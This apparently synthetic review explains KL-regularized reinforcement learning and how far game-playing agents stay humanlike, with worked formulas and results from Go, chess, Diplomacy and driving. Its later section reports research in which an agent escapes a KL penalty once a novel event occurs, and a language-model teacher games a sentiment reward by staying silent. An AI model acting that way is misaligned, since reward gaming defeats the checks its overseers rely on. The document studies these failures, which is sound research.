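# How much humanlike play survives reinforcement learning in game-playing agents

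## The agents compared, and what counts as humanlike play

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a reward or a penalty, and changes so that actions that led to reward become more likely. Over the past decade, researchers have used this method to build programs, called agents, for the board games Go, chess and Diplomacy, the video game StarCraft II, and simulated driving. Some agents learned without any human games. Others began by imitating people, and a few were penalized throughout training for departing from human behavior. Comparing them gives evidence on how much humanlike play remains after extensive training for reward.

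Much of the interest in this question comes from language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers train a language model to predict text that people wrote and then train it by reinforcement learning, a sequence similar to that of a game-playing agent that starts from human games. The question is easier to study in games because they have fixed rules, a clear score and large archives of human play.

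### Policies, values and search

A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to assign a probability to each available action in a situation. For example, a commuter's policy might be to cycle or take the bus with equal probability on dry mornings, and always take the bus in the rain. In modern game-playing agents, the policy is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A Go network takes the board position as input and outputs a probability for every legal move.

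A *value* function estimates how a game will end from a given position, much as a football fan does when giving the home side a 70 percent chance at half-time. The estimate depends on who plays the rest of the game. A position that only exact defense can hold is worth much more to a player who will find that defense than to one who will not.

An *imitation policy* is a network trained on game records to predict what people did (the literature also calls this behavioral cloning). *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the one built for the first AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. It was trained on 30 million positions from an online Go server to raise the probability it gave to the move the human had played. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues)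 used 971,000 recorded games from the top 22 percent of players. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used roughly 46,000 online games and trained only on the actions of the better-rated half of the players. "Human play" therefore means the play of a selected group, and researchers sometimes train on one group and test on another.

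In *self-play* an agent improves by playing copies or earlier versions of itself. During AlphaGo's training, the current network played a randomly chosen earlier version. The reward was +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and zero before the end of the game. After each game, the training procedure made the winner's moves more probable and the loser's moves less probable. The opponent gets stronger along with the learner, so the learner keeps facing opponents near its own level.

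*Search* means looking ahead through possible continuations before choosing an action, as a driver does who thinks through what to do if the bridge is jammed. AlphaGo and its successors use Monte Carlo tree search, which runs many simulated lines of play from the current position. At each step of a line the program follows the move with the highest sum

Q(s, a) + u(s, a), where u(s, a) is proportional to P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a)).

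Q is the average result so far of the lines that play move a in position s. P is the *prior*, the probability that a policy network gave the move beforehand, and N is the number of earlier visits. The search tries moves with high priors early, but the bonus u shrinks as visits accumulate, and the choice comes to depend mostly on Q. When a line reaches a new position, the program evaluates that position, updates the averages along the line and starts the next one. When the search ends, the program plays the move it visited most.

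Researchers usually report playing strength as an *Elo rating*, the scale used in chess clubs. Only the difference between two players' ratings is meaningful. A player with a 200-point lead is expected to win about 75 percent of games, and a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one. Ratings from different pools of players cannot be compared directly, because each pool has its own zero point.

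For the distance between two policies the standard measure is the *KL divergence*. For policies p and q in the same situation it is

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)],

with the sum running over the available actions. It is zero when the two are equal. Suppose an agent takes the bus on 90 percent of dry mornings, while the commuter splits evenly between bus and bicycle. With natural logarithms, D(agent ‖ commuter) is 0.37 and D(commuter ‖ agent) is 0.51, so the order matters. With the human policy in first place, the divergence grows large when the agent neglects something people often do. With the agent in first place, it grows large when the agent often does something people almost never do.

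### Starting from human play, and paying for leaving it

An agent can start training from the weights of an imitation policy, be penalized during training for moving away from such a policy, or both. A *human-initialized* agent starts from those weights but has no penalty, so it can drift any distance from human play. A *human-regularized* agent loses reward in proportion to its KL divergence from a fixed imitation policy, called its *anchor policy* and written τ. This penalty applies throughout training and also works on a network with random starting weights.

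AlphaGo Zero had neither. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started it from random weights, gave it the rules of Go and trained it on games against itself. AlphaZero extended the approach to chess and the Japanese game shogi. For Diplomacy, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, built DORA, also from random weights. Their main difficulty was the number of possible actions, often more than 10²⁰ in a single turn, nearly all of them useless. DORA finds good ones by making small local changes to the best candidates so far. The size of the action space is also a large part of why other teams used human games, because imitation shows the learner which actions are sensible.

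The name AlphaGo covers several programs, which do not all belong in the same group. In the 2016 system, the reinforcement learning network started as an exact copy of the imitation network and then trained only to win. AlphaGo Master, a later version, used the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but its training began with supervised learning from human games. Master also kept some handcrafted input features that Zero lacks, so human data is not the only difference between them. The Diplomacy counterpart is DNVI (deep Nash value iteration), which resembles DORA except that its policy and value networks both start from human games.

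Using a penalty without starting from a network trained on human data is rarer. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained driving agents this way in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. They fitted an anchor to as little as ten minutes of recorded human driving, froze it, and trained a separate network from scratch in simulation. The KL penalty was added to a reward of +1 for reaching a destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. Even the comparison agents trained without the penalty relied on some human data, because the simulated scenes take their starting positions and destinations from recorded traffic.

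Vinyals and colleagues started each network in AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II agent, from a policy trained to imitate human players, and kept penalizing divergence from that policy during reinforcement learning. They also drew build orders (the sequence in which a player constructs buildings and units) from human games, and sometimes gave the agent extra reward for following them. They did this to keep the agent exploring a wide range of strategies, not to make it a good model of people.

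Diplodocus, a Diplomacy agent from Meta AI, belongs with AlphaStar because its training began from the human imitation policy and value function, and the anchor stayed fixed throughout. Bakhtin and colleagues describe the training as closely following that of DORA, which started from random weights, but they list the different starting point in their appendix on self-play. The two versions, Diplodocus-Low and Diplodocus-High, are named for the strength of the penalty.

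| | No penalty for leaving human play | Penalty for leaving human play |
|---|---|---|
| **Random starting weights** | AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero, DORA | The 2026 driving agents |
| **Starting weights from an imitation policy** | AlphaGo's reinforcement-learned policy network, AlphaGo Master, DNVI | AlphaStar, Diplodocus |

Human data can also enter through search, which the table leaves out. The complete AlphaGo of 2016 took its prior P from the imitation network rather than the reinforcement-learned one, so in every position its search first tried the moves that people favor. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) explains that search with a human prior behaves approximately as if it were maximizing value minus a penalty for distance from the prior. An agent that searches this way can therefore play more like a human than its training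 alone would suggest.

In Diplomacy, the human influence can be stricter. Tree search like AlphaGo's does not work when players move at the same time, so DORA and related agents look one turn ahead instead. A network proposes a short list of actions for each player, and the program computes an approximate equilibrium among them, meaning a set of policies from which no player gains by changing alone. The program normally ignores actions that are not on the list. In one variant of DNVI, with the suffix NPU (for "no proposal update"), the human imitation network supplied the list throughout training, so human play limited the actions the agent could try even without a KL penalty. Another agent, BRBot, also trained without a KL penalty, but its opponents played the imitation policy.

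### Chess and Diplomacy

How much it matters whether an agent plays like a person depends on the kind of game. In a *two-player zero-sum game*, such as chess, Go or one-on-one StarCraft II, one player's gain is the other's loss. In theory, sound self-play algorithms converge in these games to an equilibrium policy that, if the game is balanced, does not lose on average against any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who chooses each option with equal probability cannot be beaten in the long run, and doesn't need to know anything about the opponent's habits. An agent can therefore win at chess with moves no person would make.

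In Diplomacy, seven players compete on a map of Europe with 75 provinces, 34 of which contain *supply centers*. Each player begins with three or four centers and one unit for each, and a player who controls 18 centers wins. Each turn, all players write their orders in secret and reveal them simultaneously. A unit may hold its province, move to a neighboring one, carry an army across water, or support another unit's hold or move, including another player's. In further phases, defeated units can retreat and players build or remove units. In the full game, players negotiate between turns, but most of the research uses the *no-press* version, in which players cannot talk and can signal their intentions only through their orders.

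Games often end in a draw, and the usual scoring then splits the score in proportion to the square of each player's number of centers. If three survivors hold 17, 10 and 7 centers, they score about 66, 23 and 11 percent. Seven equally good players would average 14.3 percent each, which is the baseline for an agent's score.

Diplomacy is formally a zero-sum game because the players' shares always add up to the same total, and both Diplomacy teams call it one. But with seven players, any two can gain together at the expense of a third, and a player whom nobody helps rarely does well. This mixture of shared and opposed interests makes it a *mixed-motive* game, so the guarantee for two-player games no longer applies. A popular variant keeps the rules and the map but leaves only France and Austria. Because this variant is a two-player zero-sum game, researchers can use it to separate the difficulty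 of the huge action space from that of cooperating with other players.

Getting along depends on *conventions*, which are equally good ways to coordinate that each work only if everyone follows the same one. Suppose two allies each have a unit next to an enemy province. Either one can attack while the other supports, but if both attack, their units block each other, and if both support, nothing moves. An order and its support must match exactly, so a player used to one arrangement does badly among players used to the other, however skilled they all are. Self-play can settle on either arrangement, and the score doesn't favor the one people use. Bakhtin and colleagues give language as the clearest example, since agents that learned to communicate only with each other would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

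Driving poses the same problem. Jacob and colleagues note that a self-driving car at a four-way stop has to follow the local custom about who goes first and cannot substitute its own. Cornelisse and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded only for arriving safely may learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road.

### Four meanings of "humanlike"

Researchers use the word for at least four properties, and an agent can have one without another.

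The simplest form of humanlike play is **choosing the same moves** as people. The *move-match rate* is the share of positions in which the agent's most probable move is the one the human played. It can never reach 100 percent, because people choose different moves in the same position. If 60 percent of strong players extend in some Go position and 40 percent capture, no single prediction can be right more than 60 percent of the time there. *CogniPlay* (2025), a paper on humanlike game playing, suggests estimating the highest achievable rate from how consistent the human records are. An agent can also match human moves without training on human data. For example, when only one move saves the game, any strong player will find it.

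**Giving moves similar probabilities** is a stricter standard than match rate in one way and a looser one in another. In the Go position above, an agent that always extends has the same match rate as one that extends 60 percent of the time, but only the second plays like the population. A third agent that extends 49 percent of the time and captures 51 percent has a match rate of 40 percent, although its policy is very close to the human one (the KL divergence is about 0.02). Jacob and colleagues therefore check both the top move and the whole distribution. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes human behavior as a set of overlapping and partly conflicting patterns, so an average of several human styles may not resemble any actual person.

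**Working well with human partners** is a different matter. The direct test is to have the agent play with people and record its score. That is slow and expensive, so many experiments use stand-ins for people. In Diplomacy, these are six copies of a bot that learned from human games, and in driving, they are recordings of real traffic replayed around the agent. Recorded cars do not react to the agent, and some hit its car from behind, so Cornelisse and colleagues count at-fault collisions separately.

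An agent can be a good partner for people without imitating them well, if it anticipates their mistakes. Diplodocus follows this idea. Its search models the other players as staying close to human play to varying degrees, while its own moves come from a policy that is tied much less closely to human play.

Finally, an agent can count as humanlike by **looking human to those who watch**. This idea goes back to Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge a machine by whether a questioner can tell it from a person. *Navigates Like Me* (2023) makes it a statistical criterion for video game characters, which pass if judges do no better than chance at telling them from human players. Such a test measures appearance and can penalize skill. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) gives the example of a machine that is identifiable as a machine because it does long sums instantly and correctly. Experiments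 are needed to show whether agents that are numerically close to human play also look human. In *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* (2026), 22 evaluators watched videos of agents whose movements researchers had already compared numerically with human ones.

Bakhtin and colleagues gave three expert Diplomacy players anonymized games by four agents and asked, among other things, which agent seemed most human and which they would like to cooperate with. One expert picked Diplodocus-High as the most human, "a boring human, but a human nonetheless", and also named it as the one they would least like to work with.

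## What a penalty for leaving human play guarantees

A human-regularized agent gives up some reward to stay near its anchor policy τ. How far it moves from τ depends mainly on the anchor strength λ, and a short calculation gives the exact distance for a single decision.

### The objective and its solution

Let Q(a) be the value of action a and τ(a) the probability that the anchor gives it. The agent looks for the policy π that maximizes

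Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ D(π ‖ τ).

The first term is the expected value and the second is the penalty. At the maximum, a small change in any probability π(a) must leave the total unchanged, apart from a constant c that keeps the probabilities adding up to one:

Q(a) − λ [log(π(a)/τ(a)) + 1] + c = 0.

Solving for π(a) gives

π(a) = τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The agent starts from the human probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the value of the action. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula for language models, with the base model in the place of τ.

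The formula is easier to read as odds. For two actions a and b,

π(a)/π(b) = τ(a)/τ(b) × exp((Q(a) − Q(b))/λ).

If a is better than b by λ, the agent multiplies the human odds of choosing a over b by about 2.7. If a is better by 2λ, the factor is about 7.4. λ has the same units as the game's score, so a λ of 0.1 keeps the agent less close to the anchor in a game scored from 0 to 100 than in one scored from 0 to 1. An action that the anchor never takes stays at probability zero, however good it is.

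Suppose people choose among three moves with probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and the moves win with probabilities 0.50, 0.55 and 0.80. At λ = 1, the agent plays the third move, which is by far the best, 1.3 percent of the time, hardly more than people do. At λ = 0.1 it plays that move 15 percent of the time, and at λ = 0.01 almost always. The change is abrupt because the agent's move probabilities depend exponentially on 1/λ. The agent plays the third move more often than the first when λ is below 0.30/log 70, or about 0.07.

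### How far the agent can move

A simple argument limits the divergence without solving for the policy. The agent could always copy the anchor, which costs no penalty and earns the anchor's expected value. The best policy must do at least as well, so

E_π[Q] − λ D(π ‖ τ) ≥ E_τ[Q],

where E_π[Q] is the expected value under π. Rearranging gives

D(π ‖ τ) ≤ (E_π[Q] − E_τ[Q]) / λ ≤ (max Q − min Q) / λ.

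The extra value an agent gains by departing from human play must at least offset the penalty for doing so, and that gain is limited. In the example the values span 0.30, so the distance from human play is at most 0.30/λ.

| λ | Common move | Second move | Rare strong move | Actual divergence | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 30% | 1.3% | 0.0007 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 51% | 35% | 15% | 0.29 | 3 |
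| 0.01 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 100% | 4.6 | 30 |
| 0.0001 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 100% | 4.6 | 3,000 |

The divergences are in *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms. An agent that always plays a move people choose with probability p is log(1/p) nats away from human play. In this example the largest possible divergence is log 100, or 4.6 nats, for an agent that always plays the rare move. At λ = 0.1 the bound is 3 nats, which rules out that agent but still allows one that plays the rare move about 77 percent of the time. At λ = 0.0001 the bound is 3,000 nats, so every policy satisfies it.

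The argument extends to a whole game if the opponents' policies are held fixed and the penalties add up over the moves. The expected total divergence is then at most the range of the final score divided by λ. For a score between 0 and 1 and a λ of 0.1, that is 10 nats for the entire game. The agent can diverge slightly on many moves or use all 10 nats on one, which is enough to play, with certainty, a move that people choose once in 22,000 times. With a λ of 0.0001, which Diplodocus used for most of its tournament moves, the limit is 10,000 nats even for a single turn, which is too loose to explain any resemblance to human play.

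A human-initialized agent has no such bound, because its objective does not include τ. Under one idealized learning rule, each update multiplies the probability of action a by exp(ηQ(a)), where η is the learning rate, and then rescales the probabilities. After t updates from the human policy, the agent's policy is proportional to τ(a) exp(ηtQ(a)), which is the penalized solution with λ = 1/(ηt). The agent therefore keeps moving away from the human policy as it trains. If η is 0.1, it moves as far in 100 updates as a λ of 0.1 would allow, and as far in 1,000 updates as a λ of 0.01 would allow.

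Real networks do not follow this rule exactly. A policy learns little about moves it hardly ever tries, so human habits can survive a long time when the agent does not explore the alternatives, even though nothing in the objective protects those habits.

Penalizing distance from the agent's own previous policy, as many algorithms do to keep training stable, doesn't help either. Each step is short, but the reference point moves with the agent, and only a fixed reference point limits the total distance. If the values don't change, ten rounds at λ = 1 produce the same policy as one round at λ = 0.1.

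### Which way the penalty measures distance

D(π ‖ τ) and D(τ ‖ π) can give different answers about which of two agents is closer to people. In the example, one agent could always play the common move, while another plays the rare move 30 percent of the time and otherwise divides its choices as people do. The first is closer by D(π ‖ τ), at 0.36 nats against 0.78. The second is closer by D(τ ‖ π), at 0.31 nats against infinity, because the first never plays a move that people choose 29 percent of the time.

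The choice also changes the best policy. With D(τ ‖ π) as the penalty, the solution is

π(a) = λ τ(a) / (α − Q(a)),

where α is a constant, larger than every Q(a), that makes the probabilities sum to one. At λ = 0.1 the rare move now gets 65 percent instead of 15. At λ = 0.01 the two ordinary moves keep about 3.5 percent between them, whereas under the other penalty they get less than one part in a billion. A penalty on D(π ‖ τ) is therefore better at keeping out moves that people avoid, and one on D(τ ‖ π) is better at preserving the variety of what they do.

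Diplomacy researchers have mostly used D(π ‖ τ). Jacob and colleagues chose it because it made the theory and the programming easier, and did not find the exact form critical in their experiments. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024) uses D(τ ‖ π) and weights the usual training objective by 1 − λ and the divergence by λ, so its λ is on yet another scale. Comparing λ across papers means little without checking both the formula and the scoring.

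### Tree search as a hidden penalty

AlphaGo's search contains no explicit penalty, but it behaves as if it had one. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed this by rewriting the search rule, which in full picks the move with the highest

Q(a) + c P(a) √N / (1 + n(a)).

P is the prior, as before, n(a) is the number of visits to the move, N is now the total over all moves, and c is a constant. Let y(a) be the share of visits that each move has received, counting one extra visit for each of the |A| legal moves:

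y(a) = (1 + n(a)) / (|A| + N).

Substituting this into the rule turns it into

Q(a) + λ_N P(a)/y(a), with λ_N = c√N / (|A| + N).

This expression is the rate at which the quantity

Σ y(a) Q(a) − λ_N D(P ‖ y)

rises when move a gets a slightly larger share of the visits. So each simulation goes to the move where one more visit helps most, and the visit shares follow the policy that maximizes expected value minus a penalty for leaving the prior. If that best policy stays put during the search, no move's share differs from it by more than (|A| − 1)/(|A| + N). With 30 legal moves and 1,000 simulations, the gap is under 3 percentage points.

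The penalty weakens as the search continues, because for large N the weight λ_N shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. With 30 legal moves and c = 1, it is 0.077 after 100 simulations and 0.01 after 10,000. The more time a program like the 2016 AlphaGo spends on a move, the less its human prior matters. To build humanlike players for chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues kept the search to 50 simulations and adjusted c, which reproduces the prior when very large and leaves only the values when near zero.

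In AlphaGo Zero, the penalty keeps each search near the program's own latest policy, not near human play, because the prior comes from a network that the program trains to reproduce the results of its searches. AlphaGo Master began with human games, but once self-play started, its prior changed in the same way.

### piKL-hedge and DiL-piKL

In Diplomacy the value of an order depends on what the other players order at the same moment. Jacob and colleagues therefore added the penalty to Hedge, an existing algorithm that looks for an equilibrium by having simulated players adjust to one another many times. They called the result piKL-hedge. An imitation policy supplies the list of candidate actions, up to 30 for each player, and a value network can score any combination of them. The algorithm repeats these steps:

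1. Each player computes a policy with probabilities proportional to exp{[Q̄(a) + λ log τ(a)] / (κ + λ)}. Q̄(a) is the average score that action a would have earned in the rounds so far. The number κ is large at first and shrinks toward zero as the rounds go by.
2. Each player draws an action from its policy.
3. Each player works out what every one of its own candidate actions would have scored against the actions the others just drew, including the candidates it did not choose, and updates the averages Q̄.

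In the early rounds, when the value averages rest on few samples, the large κ keeps the probabilities nearly even. As κ shrinks to zero, the formula approaches τ(a) exp(Q̄(a)/λ), which is the solution for a single decision whose values account for the other players' average behavior. After the last round, the agent plays the average of its policies over all rounds.

Jacob and colleagues prove two things about piKL-hedge. The first concerns distance from the anchor, and it holds for any number of players. It uses the notion of *regret*, which is how much better a player would have done by sticking to the best single policy in hindsight. The divergence D(π ‖ τ) of the average policy is at most

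(average regret + R) / λ,

where R is the range of possible rewards. The algorithm drives the average regret toward zero, so in the long run the bound is R/λ, the same as for a single decision.

Their other theorem is about strength and applies only to two-player zero-sum games. Let β be log(1/p), where p is the anchor's probability for its least likely candidate action. Then the average policies converge to an approximate equilibrium of the original game, in which neither player can gain more than λβ by changing policy. If λβ differs between the players, the larger value is the limit for both. A small λ therefore gives a policy that is hard to exploit.

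In a two-player zero-sum game, the two guarantees are never informative at the same λ. Divergence from the anchor is at most β, so the first bound, R/λ, is informative only when λ is greater than R/β. A player can gain at most R by switching strategies, so the second bound, λβ, is informative only when λ is less than R/β. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the anchor plays its rarest action 1 percent of the time, this threshold is about 0.22. Jacob and colleagues built agents that were much stronger than their anchors and predicted human moves about as well or better, but this is an experimental result that one would not have predicted from the theorems alone.

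For Diplodocus, Bakhtin and colleagues changed only how λ is set. In their version, distributional lambda piKL (DiL-piKL), each simulated player draws a new λ from a fixed distribution at the start of every round and computes its policy with that value. The players can be pictured as a population of types, with nobody knowing anyone else's type. Those with a large λ play much like the people in the records, while those with a small λ mostly pursue reward.

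A mixture of λ values describes human error better than a single λ can. If a blunder and a move that is better by 0.3 are equally common in human play, the blunder is a twentieth as likely as the better move at λ = 0.1, and about one ten-trillionth as likely at λ = 0.01. People who usually play well still blunder now and then, and a population with some players at λ = 0.1 reproduces those occasional blunders.

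Diplodocus computes the equilibrium using the whole distribution of λ for every player, including itself. It then picks its own action with a small λ. The other players do not know its type, so they still treat it as an ordinary member of the population. Bakhtin and colleagues describe the result as a compromise between copying people, playing the best response to a copy of them, and playing an equilibrium.

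DiL-piKL provably gives every type low regret once the penalty counts as part of its reward. For a fixed λ and learning rate, total regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so the average per round quickly approaches zero. This holds in games with any number of players. In two-player zero-sum games, the policies themselves, and not just their averages, also provably converge to the unique equilibrium of the game with the penalties included. No such uniqueness result covers seven-player Diplomacy, where low regret means that each simulated player has adapted well to what the others did. It doesn't establish whether they all settled on play that people would recognize.

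### One destination or many

Self-play in a two-player zero-sum game pushes toward *minimax* play, the policy with the best worst-case result. If one copy of the agent has a habit that an opponent can exploit, the other copy earns reward by exploiting it, and the first copy keeps losing until it drops the habit. Training settles only at an equilibrium, where neither copy can gain by changing its own policy. The game may have several equilibria, but they all have the same value, and neither player does worse if the two take their policies from different ones.

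In theory, starting from human games rather than random weights should affect how fast an agent reaches the equilibrium, but not how strong it eventually becomes. This assumes a sound algorithm and enough training. A naive learner can cycle between strategies, from rock to paper to scissors and back, and a large network may stop improving well short of the equilibrium.

Human moves can survive this process if they are good, or if several moves are equally good, as is common in a Go position that is already won. If Q(a) equals Q(b), the odds formula gives π(a)/π(b) = τ(a)/τ(b) for any λ above zero. Even an anchor far too weak for the bound to be informative therefore keeps the human proportions among equally good moves. An agent that only started from human play may keep them too, but if random variation in training shifts them, nothing restores them.

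This matters much more in mixed-motive games, where equally good options include different ways of cooperating. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that even unlimited computing power would not help self-play find the conventions people use, because a complex game may have arbitrarily many. Just 20 independent conventions with two options each make over a million combinations, and people might use only one. The same problem arises between machines. In earlier work that Bakhtin and colleagues cite, two equally well-trained Diplomacy agents, trained separately, could each look very weak when playing among copies of the other.

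Starting from human play makes the agent humanlike at first, but its training partners can change along with it. If all the copies gradually adopt a new way of supporting each other's attacks, none of them does worse, because no human is playing who would be confused by it.

An anchor makes this harder, to a degree that depends on the stakes. In the earlier example, two allies must decide which unit attacks and which supports. Here, people follow one arrangement 90 percent of the time, and a successful attack is worth 1 and a failed one 0. If an agent's partner has already switched to the opposite arrangement, following the human one yields almost nothing. Switching as well gives 1, minus a penalty of λ log 10, or 2.3λ. At λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.23 and switching is still better, so the opposite arrangement is an equilibrium too, even with the penalty counted. At λ = 1 the penalty is 2.3,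 and only the human arrangement is an equilibrium.

Even a weak penalty can lead two allies to follow human custom at the start, when neither has reason to expect one arrangement over the other. In DiL-piKL, some of the simulated partners always have a large λ, so they stay closer to human custom. An agent that abandons that custom therefore loses actual reward and also incurs the penalty.

### Where the anchor has little to go on

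All these guarantees concern distance from the imitation policy, which is a good guide to human play only in situations with enough human data. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) bounds the error of an imitator that works from counts of an expert's actions. The bound for each state shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of times the expert visited that state, and it is almost uninformative for states the expert never visited. Strong agents are likely to reach such states, because playing better than people, or just differently, leads to positions that are rare in human records.

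False confidence can cause problems there. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) studied simulated robots whose imitation policies predict a movement together with a margin of uncertainty. That margin should grow away from the demonstrations, but in their neural networks it shrank almost to zero. The penalty depends on the squared gap between the agent's movement and the predicted one, divided by twice the square of the margin. A gap of 0.1 adds 0.5 nats to the penalty if the margin is 0.1, and 50 nats if it is 0.01. The agent is then pulled hardest toward the anchor where the anchor's predictions are worst. The robots learned faster and performed better with a different kind of imitation policy, whose uncertainty does grow away from the data. The formula is for continuous movements, so it does not carry over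 directly to a choice among chess moves, but a network that assigns too much probability to one human reply would cause the same kind of problem.

The penalty can also rule out too little. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that a careful imitator in an unfamiliar situation must leave some probability on actions that the people it imitates would never take, because it cannot be sure they wouldn't. An agent trained for reward can then learn to take those actions. Even if the imitator τ is close to people and the agent is close to τ, the agent's divergence from people can therefore be large. Suppose people never make a certain move, but τ gives it a probability of 1 percent. D(human ‖ τ), the quantity that imitation training reduces, is then only 0.01 nats. An agent that copies τ exactly has zero divergence from it, but D(agent ‖ human)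 is infinite because the agent sometimes makes a move that people never make.

The paper's main theorem describes a failure worse than an occasional strange move, which may be harmless. It assumes an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. Each explanation of how people behave has a twin that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and from then on predicts behavior that maximizes reward. Both fit the data equally well, since the data don't include the event. If the twin takes 10 more bits to write down, it gets about a thousandth of the original's weight. An agent can wait for the event and then switch to the twin's behavior. The switch adds a one-time penalty of about 7 nats, after which the agent can pursue reward indefinitely with almost no further penalty. More data helps very little,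 because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

To test part of this, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model, Mixtral, to play a teacher in conversation with a student played by the same model without this training. The more positive the student's replies sounded, the higher the reward. Instead of setting λ, they gave the agent a fixed allowance of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. They had tried a constant penalty first, but it was either so weak that the agent ignored it after finding a high-reward strategy, or so strong that it never learned anything.

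When allowed 20 nats of divergence, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came early, as the agent established the silence, and continuing it added little. With a limit of 10 nats, it did the same less reliably. Another language model compared transcripts and rated the original teacher above the 10-nat version in 85 percent of cases and above the 20-nat version in 89 percent. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly answers a student with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations, so the agent was probably further from human behavior than 10 nats suggested. Lengthening the conversation without raising the limit did not make the silence less frequent. They conclude that developers should watch the total divergence rather than the average per word.

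The experiment supports the idea that an agent can adopt simple, unhuman behavior despite the penalty, but Cohen and colleagues say it does not confirm the theorem. The theorem requires behavior that is simple because it earns the most reward, and silence is simple regardless of the reward it earns.

In a board game, designers want the agent to win, so unusual play in a new position is not in itself a failure. It can still take the agent far from human play. In a familiar position, a move that people choose once in 10,000 times carries a penalty of 9.2 nats. If the agent steers into a position where the anchor can't predict what people do and spreads its probability evenly over 30 moves, each move carries a penalty of 3.4 nats, so the penalty no longer favors human moves. With a completely even anchor, the agent still makes mistakes, but they are not especially human. Jacob and colleagues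 note that piKL-hedge then converges to a *quantal response equilibrium*, a standard model of imperfect players in which the chance of a mistake depends only on how much it lowers the player's expected payoff.

Commenters on a post about the paper *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* on the forum LessWrong questioned how much an anchor should do. One wrote that the approach works only until someone wants a machine to do what they could not do themselves. Another answered that if rewards can be extended to new situations, ideas of normal behavior probably can be too. The reply was that rewards extend further, because it is reasonable to reward a win at chess even if the person would not have considered the moves that led to it. That is a fair point about chess, where nobody has to cooperate with the winner, but it has less force in Diplomacy, where allies need to understand the moves.

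Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator as a remedy. It keeps a set of plausible explanations of human behavior and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the true explanation is in the set, staying close to this imitator guarantees staying at least as close to the people. The probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the agent stops and asks a person what to do. These requests become rarer over time, but an agent has nobody to ask during a tournament game. Cohen and colleagues also know of no practical way to compute such an imitator.

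## How often strong agents choose the human move

Researchers have used large numbers of human games of Go and chess to measure how often agents choose the move the human played.

### AlphaGo Zero on professional games

Silver and colleagues measured how often AlphaGo Zero, which trained from scratch, chose the same move as the human player. For comparison, they trained a network of the same design to predict moves in amateur games from an online Go server. They tested both networks on professional games, without search.

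The human-trained network chose the professional's move in 54.3 percent of positions. An AlphaGo Zero network of the same size (20 blocks of layers) chose it in 49.0 percent after three days of self-play, and a network with 40 blocks chose it in 51.3 percent after 40 days.

*Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) gives a 0.35 percent chance that a random legal move matches the human move in the middle of a Go game, where positions have about 296 legal moves each. AlphaGo Zero therefore went from almost no agreement with human moves to about half without seeing a human game, and training on human games added only 3 to 5 percentage points. Most of the agreement must come from Go itself, because the same moves are good whoever plays them.

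A match rate therefore means little unless it is compared with that of an agent trained without human data. If a human-initialized agent still matches 50 percent of professional moves after long reinforcement learning, that doesn't show that half of its human play survived, because AlphaGo Zero reached about the same figure without human data. Only a higher match rate than that of a from-scratch agent of similar strength would suggest human influence. Silver and colleagues give no match rate for AlphaGo Master, which started from human games, so their results don't show whether such a difference remains after reinforcement learning.

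The gap also depends on whose games the network trains on and which program is the baseline. The human-trained network learned from amateur games and matched 60.4 percent of moves in other amateur games. Jacob and colleagues trained theirs on professional games, and it matched 57.8 percent of moves in later professional games. They also tested three networks from KataGo, an open-source Go program that learns by self-play. These ranged from strong amateur to superhuman level and matched about 35, 43 and 43 percent of moves, at least 14 points below their human-trained network.

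The agreement rate also depends on which positions are tested. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* took positions from the middle of strong amateurs' games and dropped those where the outcome was already clear. The players' moves matched KataGo's choice after search in 39.5 percent of the remaining positions. KataGo's network without search matched that choice in only 74.0 percent, so search changed the program's own move in about a quarter of them.

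AlphaGo Zero chose the professionals' move less often than the human-trained network did, but not because it was worse at evaluating their games. Its 20-block network predicted the winners more accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207. With search added to both networks, AlphaGo Zero also became the stronger player within the first 24 hours of its training. Silver and colleagues suggest that it may have learned a strategy "qualitatively different to human play".

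### Chess engines and players of different ratings

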